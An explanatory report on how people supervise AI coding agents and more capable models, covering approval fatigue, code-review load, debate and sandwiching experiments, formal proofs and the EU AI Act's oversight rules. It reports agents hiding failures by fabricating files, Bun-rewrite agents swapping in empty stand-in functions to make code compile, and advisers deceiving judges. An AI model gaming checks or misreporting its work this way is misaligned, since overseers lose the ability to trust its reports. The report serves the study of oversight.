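Most language models that physicians check only write text, and a person decides whether to act on it. Software engineers increasingly supervise models that act by themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic develops the Claude language models and the coding agent Claude Code. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public service for developers.

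Suppose a hospital's engineer asks an agent to correct a rounding error in the program that calculates drug doses. The agent finds the relevant code, edits it and runs the program's tests. If the tests fail, it reads the error messages and tries again. It may work for a minute or for hours before it finishes or stops to ask a question.

### Where an engineer can step in

Before the agent starts, the engineer decides which files it may change and what counts as finished. For software that calculates drug doses, she might require that doses for newborns stay correct to a hundredth of a milligram. Setting that requirement takes domain expertise, because an engineer who doesn't know how small those doses are won't think to include it.

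While the agent works, an engineer can require it to request permission for each command (being "in the loop") or let it run and interrupt when something looks wrong (being "on the loop"). Afterwards she can review the result, usually a pull request, which is a set of proposed edits that a colleague normally reads before they become part of the main program.

An engineer who runs ten agents at once can't follow any of them closely, so she relies on the summaries they write of their own work, and these summaries can mislead her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files. Developers learned of some of the 2026 incidents involving their agents only weeks later.

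### Approving one command at a time

Permission prompts wear people out, even though they look like the strictest form of supervision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people supervising a coding agent refuse dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

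Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why five in six testers approved the command when they had seen few prompts. They may not have read it, or may not have expected anything dangerous in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Developers working on their own systems may be more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to publish a low figure, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of the prompts.

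Still, real users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before it starts work. People evidently do read the plans, even if some rejections are matters of taste.

Approval prompts can be worthwhile even when the detection rate is low. If the detection rate is the testers' 13.6%, and the false override rate is roughly the 3% of prompts that real users reject, the ratio between them is about 4.5. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure), the formula from the first section implies that requiring approval is worthwhile when a dangerous command does at least 220 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. Deleting a hospital's database would easily do that much harm.

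But the formula leaves out the engineer's time. At those rates, she would answer about 7,400 prompts for every dangerous command she stopped, which would take ten hours at five seconds each. At the tired testers' rate of 5%, stopping one would take 28 hours. She could make better use of that time on the plan, or on the few commands that nobody can undo. In Anthropic's sample of almost a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so prompts for those alone would interrupt her about eight times in 1,000 actions.

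An engineer who reviews only the commands that an automated check flags as dangerous will never see the dangerous ones it passes as safe. The programmer Simon Willison considers such a check better than constant requests for approval, but points out that Anthropic's check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the company's own test.

### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's study of autonomy, published in February 2026, covers how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this share exceeds 40%. Interruptions also become more common, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

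Anthropic interprets this as a better use of attention. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good supervision means being able to intervene when it matters, and approving every step adds little.

The figures are also consistent with weaker oversight by experienced users. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that these users intervene only slightly more often, despite giving the agent much more freedom. Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares are the same for new and experienced users, interruptions that supply context or corrections rise with experience from about 1.6% of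 turns to 2.9%. That increase is small, given that experienced users also stop approving each step in another fifth of sessions.

Counts of interruptions can't settle either account, because they don't measure how many errors people missed. Users who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since people who distrusted the agent may have given up long before. Testing the same people with planted errors as they gained experience would be much more informative.

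The same problem affects AI companies' self-reported figures on their own staff. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session inside the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on its users' hardest tasks doubled. If the success rate is accurate, staff probably had less to correct, but interventions would also have fallen if staff had stopped noticing errors.

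People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. On Anthropic's public service, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude Code partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, like a driverless car requesting advice, it asks only when it detects that it is unsure.

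### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They think the view that engineers are complacent is closer to the truth, and they blame the design of the agents.

The user wants the agent to finish a job but is also supposed to stop it doing harm. An agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, so the user turns to shortcuts. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep the developer's judgment in practice. Bainbridge made the same argument about earlier machines.

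Tired supervisors can create a feedback loop in how AI agents are trained. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including whether they approve the output. A tired supervisor approves a confident, easily skimmed summary that an alert one would question. If the company treats that approval as success in training, the next version of the agent may produce more such summaries, and its supervisors will scrutinise them even less.

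They propose remedies in six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Have users record their own view before seeing the agent's; ask what assumption an approval rests on |
| Better-chosen decisions | Limit what the agent may do alone; present related changes together; automate routine checks |
| Monitoring the supervisor | Track review times; plant known errors; audit past approvals |
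| Training | Regular work without AI; practice at telling fluent output from correct output |
| Workload | Enforced breaks, rotation and shared shifts |
| Role design | Choose people with the right expertise; separate the supervisor from whoever benefits from approval |

The position paper did not test these remedies on people supervising agents, and some have a mixed record elsewhere. Radiologists in the Milan study who formed their own view first were almost as easily misled as those who hadn't. Bainbridge advised against artificial failures because operators would lose trust in the system, though occasional planted errors may do less damage if the supervisor learns about them afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance. Friction can also fail, because supervisors soon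 start clicking through a question that appears at every approval.

The evidence for lasting harm is also limited. Much of it concerns other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or relies on self-reports. The predicted feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it happening in a deployed agent. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learnt to judge search results. They argue that a search engine only returns pages to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise as they happen. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust to them. Such rapid change would also limit the existing evidence, because findings about how people handled last year's agents may not hold for this year's.

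Breaks, rotation and separate reviewers help with ordinary tiredness and conflicts of interest, which are well-established problems, so the case for these measures doesn't depend on the slogan.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how AI coding affects code review. It studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within twelve months. The company provided records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

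Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise would have happened without AI. He et al. compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and estimate that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

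The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

The percentages show only part of the change because the total number of pull requests more than tripled. The table converts the percentages to counts, with 310 later pull requests for every 100 at the start.

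| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People therefore did more reviewing, but the amount of code that entered the program without human review grew about ninefold. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment. This suggests a limit on how much code a person can properly examine in a month.

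It's less clear that this did any harm. Developers did not undo merged changes more often, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes within two weeks. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps many of the human reviews never caught much. But developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and a subtle flaw in a dose calculator could go unnoticed for a year. He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that such coarse, short-term measures can't rule out some decline.

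Reviewers' workload explains the thinner review better than any special trust in AI does. When the researchers compared changes by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written changes were just as likely as human-written ones to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

Data from other organisations also point to workload, with some complications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace of AI, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. Among people who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early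 2024, before they had agents, so these developers already worked with less review than most. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests made by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little ownership of the code had their AI-assisted pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### One engineer and 64 agents

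If people can't read all the code, they need other ways to know that it works. Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, is an unusually well-documented example. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having agents translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which can prevent many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes and leaks. He used about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

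The change added just over a million lines. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would have needed about 2,000 hours to read them, so Sumner had to rely largely on machines to check the work. The Rust compiler, which turns source code into a working program, reported about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. Bun's existing test suite, with over a million checks, was written in a third language, so it could test the old and new versions in the same way. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

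Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the edited code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The mistakes they caught included code that freed the same memory twice, which the compiler had accepted.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and correcting the process instead of the code. His own contribution fell into a few kinds of judgment:

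- He chose to translate everything at once, and as literally as possible, so that his team would still recognise the code. He then spent about three hours working out with Claude how Zig patterns should map to Rust, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.
- He noticed when agents were meeting the letter of an instruction. Told to make the code compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.
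- Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running and that none had been skipped, and he read a lot of the old and new code side by side.

Sumner created Bun and wrote its first version himself, so his case shows what one of the best-qualified supervisors could do. He had domain expertise in the program and system knowledge of how agents go wrong. An engineer without that knowledge could have started the same workflows, but she might not have recognised the stand-ins as a problem, because the error count would have been falling as she hoped.

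Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, or faults that the old version did not have. In one, a temporary number left in the code cut the limit on stored filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. In another, an instruction ran in the version that developers use for debugging but disappeared from the released one. The tests had passed because none of them covered these cases. (A formal proof could cover every case, but only if somebody could state exactly what Bun should do.)

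Nineteen faults in a million lines is a good result, and Sumner says the team has fixed them all and that the new version also fixes 128 older bugs. But he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used one of the company's unreleased models. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the software works. He inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found signs that it was running on the new Bun. The task also suited agents unusually well, because the old program defined the correct behaviour. A hospital that commissions a new dose calculator has no earlier version to compare it with. Its engineers would have to write the tests from their knowledge of medicine and the hospital, and any misunderstanding would end up in both the tests and the program.

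### Learning to supervise when AI does the work

Sumner learnt Bun by building it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether developers can acquire such knowledge while AI writes the code. The researchers asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete short programming tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help.

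The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those without it, and did not finish the coding task significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin attribute the higher scores of the developers without AI to their having run into errors and solved them alone.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the coding generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts, or questioned it about the code it had written, scored 65% or more. The researchers did not assign people to these approaches, so stronger or more curious developers may have chosen the better ones. The experiment was also small, and a quiz straight after a short task can't show what someone will know after a year on the job. The assistant answered questions in a chat window, and an agent that does the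 whole task leaves even fewer errors for a beginner to solve.

Supervising agents is much like debugging, so a company that lets its juniors delegate everything may be using up expertise that it isn't replacing. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that people who learn a task with an agent may never develop the skills needed to take over from it. Code review also used to pass on some of this knowledge. At the company He and colleagues studied, juniors could expect a written comment from a colleague on about two in five pull requests before the change and one in five afterwards.

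Companies could separate training from production. A junior engineer might build some features without AI and use it only for explanations on others, then debug a faulty program alone before the company lets her approve an agent's work. This would slow her down at first, and a company that judges her by merged pull requests would penalise her. Experienced engineers also need to keep their debugging skills, so there is a case for making senior staff take the same test, much as airlines send captains back to the simulator.

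## Judging AI answers beyond the supervisor's own knowledge

An engineer who has kept up her debugging skills can find out whether an agent's code is right if she has enough time. Extra time helps less when the AI is more capable at the task than anyone available to check it. A clinic without a haematologist might ask a model about a rare clotting disorder and get an answer that none of its doctors could fault, even if it was wrong. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervision that would keep working as AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them.

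Such methods are hard to test. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people, by definition, struggle to judge performance on the tasks that need these methods. Without known correct answers, nobody can measure a supervisor's detection rate or false override rate.

### Non-experts supervise, experts grade

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this problem, known as "sandwiching". Experimenters choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They are in the position everyone would be in with a more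 capable system, except that experts can still catch their mistakes.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version that used multiple-choice questions with known answers instead of expert graders. Five people answered exam questions, many in specialised subjects. Another five answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story. Participants could question a chatbot freely, and in the second task the chatbot had the full text.

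| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants and the chatbot together did better than either alone, which is unusual for human-AI pairs. Participants trusted the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some cleared the conversation and asked about each possible answer separately, to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. In the story task, they asked for a quotation and looked it up. These habits draw on system knowledge and oversight skill, and they helped people who still lacked the domain expertise.

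The experiment's design favors the method in two ways. The researchers revealed the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which tactics worked, although their accuracy barely improved between the first half and the second. The researchers also left out the best performer in each of the two groups because both had beaten the model without help, leaving four people per task.

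The participants' confidence is more worrying. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% without the chatbot to 80% with it, overtaking their accuracy. The group's combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but was right on only 81% of those 84. A supervisor who feels certain of a wrong answer has little reason to call a specialist.

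### Debate before a judge who hasn't read the text

When a person questions a single chatbot, no other system challenges its answers. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges between them. Their method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument might still recognise it when the opposing system pointed it out.

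In two early experiments, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success. The debaters were people, most of them from New York University's debating team. Two debaters who had read a science-fiction story defended different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers had assigned the wrong answer to defend half the time.

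Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a single adviser. Dishonest advisers deceived them 40% of the time, often by withholding the passage that would have settled the question. In a debate, the opponent could quote that passage. Some judges were much better than others, and the top half were right in at least 90% of their debates. None of them had read the stories, so domain expertise doesn't explain the difference. Some of it was probably luck, because each judge saw so few debates.

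When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over a single adviser. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with one adviser. GPT-4 argued poorly and rarely found the useful passages. It was also unconvincing when it defended the wrong answer, and judges did better in those cases than when it defended the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024).

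| Judge who had not read the story | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive models made the AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. If the result holds for human judges, training models on people's approval could make the models better at misleading a supervisor who hears only one side. Letting the human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

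However, an AI that is wrong half the time is a very bad adviser. Suppose a judge picks the right side 88% of the time, whether the AI's original answer is right or wrong. By the formula in the first section, she improves only on an AI that is right less than 88% of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because a judge who knew that the AI was usually right would probably want stronger evidence before overruling it. She could also refer doubtful cases to someone else. Khan and colleagues set aside the human judgments made with less than 75% confidence. In one form of debate, this left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

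Hiding the story is also only a stand-in for missing expertise. These judges lacked information, but any fluent reader could understand the right sentence once they saw it. A hospital manager might not understand the right sentence from a paper on clotting disorders, and the debater with the wrong answer could offer her an equally convincing misreading. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the debaters in their experiment had an advantage over the judges only in access to the story. They add that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Michael and colleagues say that on harder questions, both sides' best arguments might be too complex for the judge to follow.

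So there is fair evidence that debate helps a competent reader who has no time to study the source, but much less evidence that it helps someone who couldn't understand the source even with time. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may be better at both exposing lies and telling them.

### Research that only specialists could grade

Story questions have one right answer, but in open-ended work people also have to judge whether an answer is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for the people best qualified to do this. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments for each question. Researchers who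 had worked on the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

Both papers were rejected, one with a score of 2 out of 6 and the other with a 1. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and supplied code to reproduce every result. A supervisor without research experience could have rerun that code, got the same numbers and concluded that the work was sound.

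The agents went wrong in interpreting their results. One task was to find a way to detect when new data differ from a model's usual data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". He also could not quickly tell which parts of the paper mattered, and a non-specialist would find this even harder.

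AI reviewers were some help. The agents sent their drafts to another copy of the model and to three outside reviewing tools, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. One AI review included essentially Nguyen's point, that failure with six hand-designed measures doesn't prove that nothing would work. But the reviews listed the fatal flaws among many trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

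The agent's own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer was judging quality or would have rejected any paper. To find out, somebody would have to give it good papers as well.

The human verdicts have weaknesses too. The graders assessed only two papers, knew that an AI had written them, and had their own preferred answers to the questions. But a second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways, so the problem was not limited to one model. Less specialised graders might also have been less reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Sandwiching assumes that experts can judge who was right at the end. In research, those experts may need to have spent months on the same question and be able to spend days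 on the grading.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, a computer can do part of the expert's job. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check whether each step follows from the ones before. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, presents such formal proofs as a remedy for language models' unreliability at mathematics.

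OpenAI tried this remedy publicly on 8 September 2026, when it published an AI-generated solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), as both a written proof and a Lean version. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page written proof was correct but had learnt very little from it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the paper was "not written for humans".

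Someone who couldn't follow a page of the written proof could still run the checker on the Lean version. If the proof passes, she can be confident that the formal theorem follows from its definitions and the usual axioms of mathematics. She still has to trust the checker and check that the proof uses no extra assumptions, which Lean can list. This catches errors of logic more reliably than almost any specialist could, and the checker's accuracy doesn't decline over a long proof.

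But the formal theorem may not mean what people think it means. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. If the formal version omits the word "positive", an AI could disprove it with *x* = 0 and *y* = *z* = 1, and Lean would accept the disproof. A theorem's conditions might also contradict each other, in which case the proof can be valid but apply to no actual case. The missing word in the Fermat example is easy to spot, but noticing that a definition of "smooth flow" is slightly too weak takes a specialist.

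The fluid problem shows how a summary's wording can mislead readers about what has been proved. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for a proof of any one of four statements, A to D. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. Those two allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, while A and B do not. OpenAI does not mention the force in its opening summary, writing only that fluid motion "can develop a singularity in finite time", meaning that a quantity such as the velocity becomes infinite. A reader could easily conclude that this can happen without an outside force, which a proof of C or D need not establish.

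### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

A month later, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts. They covered 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

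The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *‘Give this paper a good review’*. Lean would normally reject a step that depended on a wrong sign, so probably nobody had formalised that argument. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists faults in their proofs, statements, conditions and citations. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the true share with faults is probably higher because this figure includes only problems found almost immediately.

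Lean could have caught the faulty proofs, but it can't check whether a statement is the intended one, whether a citation is right, or whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions could all have passed a formal check, but they weren't new. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these problems, pointed out that the model had only found existing solutions that he had missed, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

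Knowing the prompt makes it easier to judge whether a formal statement matches the question. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI did not publish its prompts with these manuscripts, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

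It also matters who writes the formal statement. If the same model writes both the statement and the proof, and nobody reads the statement closely, a misunderstanding can end up in both, just as an engineer's misunderstanding can end up in both a program and its tests. For an earlier batch of results, OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff had helped to formalise the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness.

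### Fewer specialists, or specialists doing other work

The case for replacing specialists is strongest when they have already stated the question precisely. The Clay Institute announced its prize problems in 2000, and once specialists agree on a faithful formal version of one, anyone with a computer can check any number of attempted proofs against it. OpenAI says formalising and checking its solution took 17 hours, whereas mathematicians may need months or years to accept a major result.

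Specialists have examined the wording of few problems this carefully. For the rest, a specialist has to read the formal statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Suppose that she takes a week to check a whole result and a day to check a formal statement (both figures are invented). Checking the 372 groups of results would then take 372 weeks of specialists' time if none had formal proofs, about 247 weeks if 42% did, and about 74 weeks if all did. But a company that published five times as many results, all with formal proofs, would again need 372 weeks of specialists' time.

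Giving the remaining work to another AI has risks. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* warns that an AI overseer may have hidden biases or be exploited by a more powerful model. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers couldn't tell fatal objections from minor ones. In the debates run by Khan and colleagues, AI judges did worse than people. Still, a tool that lists 30 possible flaws could save an expert time, as long as she decides which of them matter.

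On this evidence, tools mostly change where specialists are needed. Tools can check steps once somebody has fixed the question and the rules of evidence, but specialists are still needed to state the question beforehand and to judge afterwards whether the answer is new, important or usable. This can reduce the number of specialists a given amount of work requires, but it doesn't lower the expertise the remaining specialists need. It may even raise it, because mathematicians learn what a good definition looks like largely by writing proofs, and may get less practice at that.

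Most critical tasks offer even less scope for replacement than mathematics, because no formal statement defines the right treatment for a patient. Borrowing from the story experiments, the clinic's doctors could still ask the model which passage of a treatment guideline its answer relies on, find that passage themselves, and have a second model argue that it doesn't apply. This would expose an invented quotation. But if the guideline was written for adults and the patient is nine, someone has to know whether that matters, and the doctors may need to call a haematologist.

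## The EU AI Act's rules on who may oversee high-risk AI

A clinic that uses an AI model largely decides for itself who is qualified to check the model's answers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, will restrict that choice for systems it classes as high-risk by requiring organisations to assign competent people to oversee them. The Act doesn't define competence or explain how to test for it.

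### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of what people use it for or because of the product it is or belongs to. In the second case, the AI must be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require a third-party conformity assessment (roughly, an outside check). These laws cover medical devices, so a tool that detects bleeding on head scans would normally be high-risk.

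The Act also classifies systems as high-risk if their use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A program that ranks job applicants is a typical example. A provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk despite being on the list, but must document its reasons.

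Many AI systems used in critical work fall outside these rules. The Act excludes AI used only for military purposes, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This exclusion would cover an air-defence system like Patriot. Aircraft and road vehicles have their own safety laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that those laws are expected to adopt matching requirements "in due course". Software development is not on the Annex III list, so a coding agent is usually exempt even if it works on a hospital's dose calculator.

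### What Article 14 requires

The Act distinguishes the provider, which puts a system on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider's product. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and the provider must supply it so that they can do five things. The right-hand column below is this report's interpretation of the expertise involved, which the Act does not specify.

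| What the overseer must be able to do | What this draws on |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | System knowledge |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | Oversight skill |
| Interpret its output correctly | System knowledge and domain expertise |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Domain expertise, oversight skill and authority |
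| Intervene, or stop it safely | A working stop control, and the judgment to use it |

A provider could meet much of this list with a clear manual, a good display and a stop button. The Act requires the product to enable the overseer to do what the list describes "as appropriate and proportionate", so the provider doesn't have to show that any particular person can do it.

The second ability is the least demanding, because being aware of automation bias is much easier than resisting it. The physicians in Pakistan whose 20-hour course covered AI errors still did worse when the model's advice was wrong. Article 14 also doesn't limit mistaken overrides. It provides for two of the three aims of oversight, handover and error detection, but doesn't require the third, that the person and the machine do better together than the machine alone.

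For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the Act bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a stadium uses face recognition to spot banned supporters, and two people check each match. Each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches (all rates here are invented). If their errors are independent, only 4% of false matches get past both. But a visitor who closely resembles a banned supporter may fool both checkers for the same reason, and the figure could then approach 20%. Requiring two confirmations also means that more true matches are rejected. If each checker independently rejects 5% of them, the pair will reject nearly 10%. The benefit therefore depends on whether the second person judges the match separately or just countersigns.

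The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. Article 26 gives some protection by barring police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a match from recorded footage.

### Choosing the overseer

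*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Otherwise, the deployer may organise oversight as it chooses.

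Article 26 requires no degree, licence, examination or minimum experience, and sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. By contrast, Germany's technical supervisor needs an engineering qualification, and reactor operators at most American plants need an individual licence. Victoria McClune complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) that nobody specifies who the overseer is. In many companies, she writes, the job goes to senior staff who were let go and then returned as contractors.

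The sentence is vague because it has to cover radiologists, bank credit officers and recruiters, and no single qualification would suit all three. But a general law could have required each deployer to test its overseers on the system they will oversee, much as the reactor rules do for each plant.

Article 4, on AI literacy, doesn't fill the gap. It applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, and originally required them to ensure sufficient literacy among their staff. Under the July amendment, they must only take measures to support its development, and they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers were responding to complaints about the burden on smaller companies. The law firm CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* explained that even the stricter version required no certificate, but advised companies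 to keep records of training.

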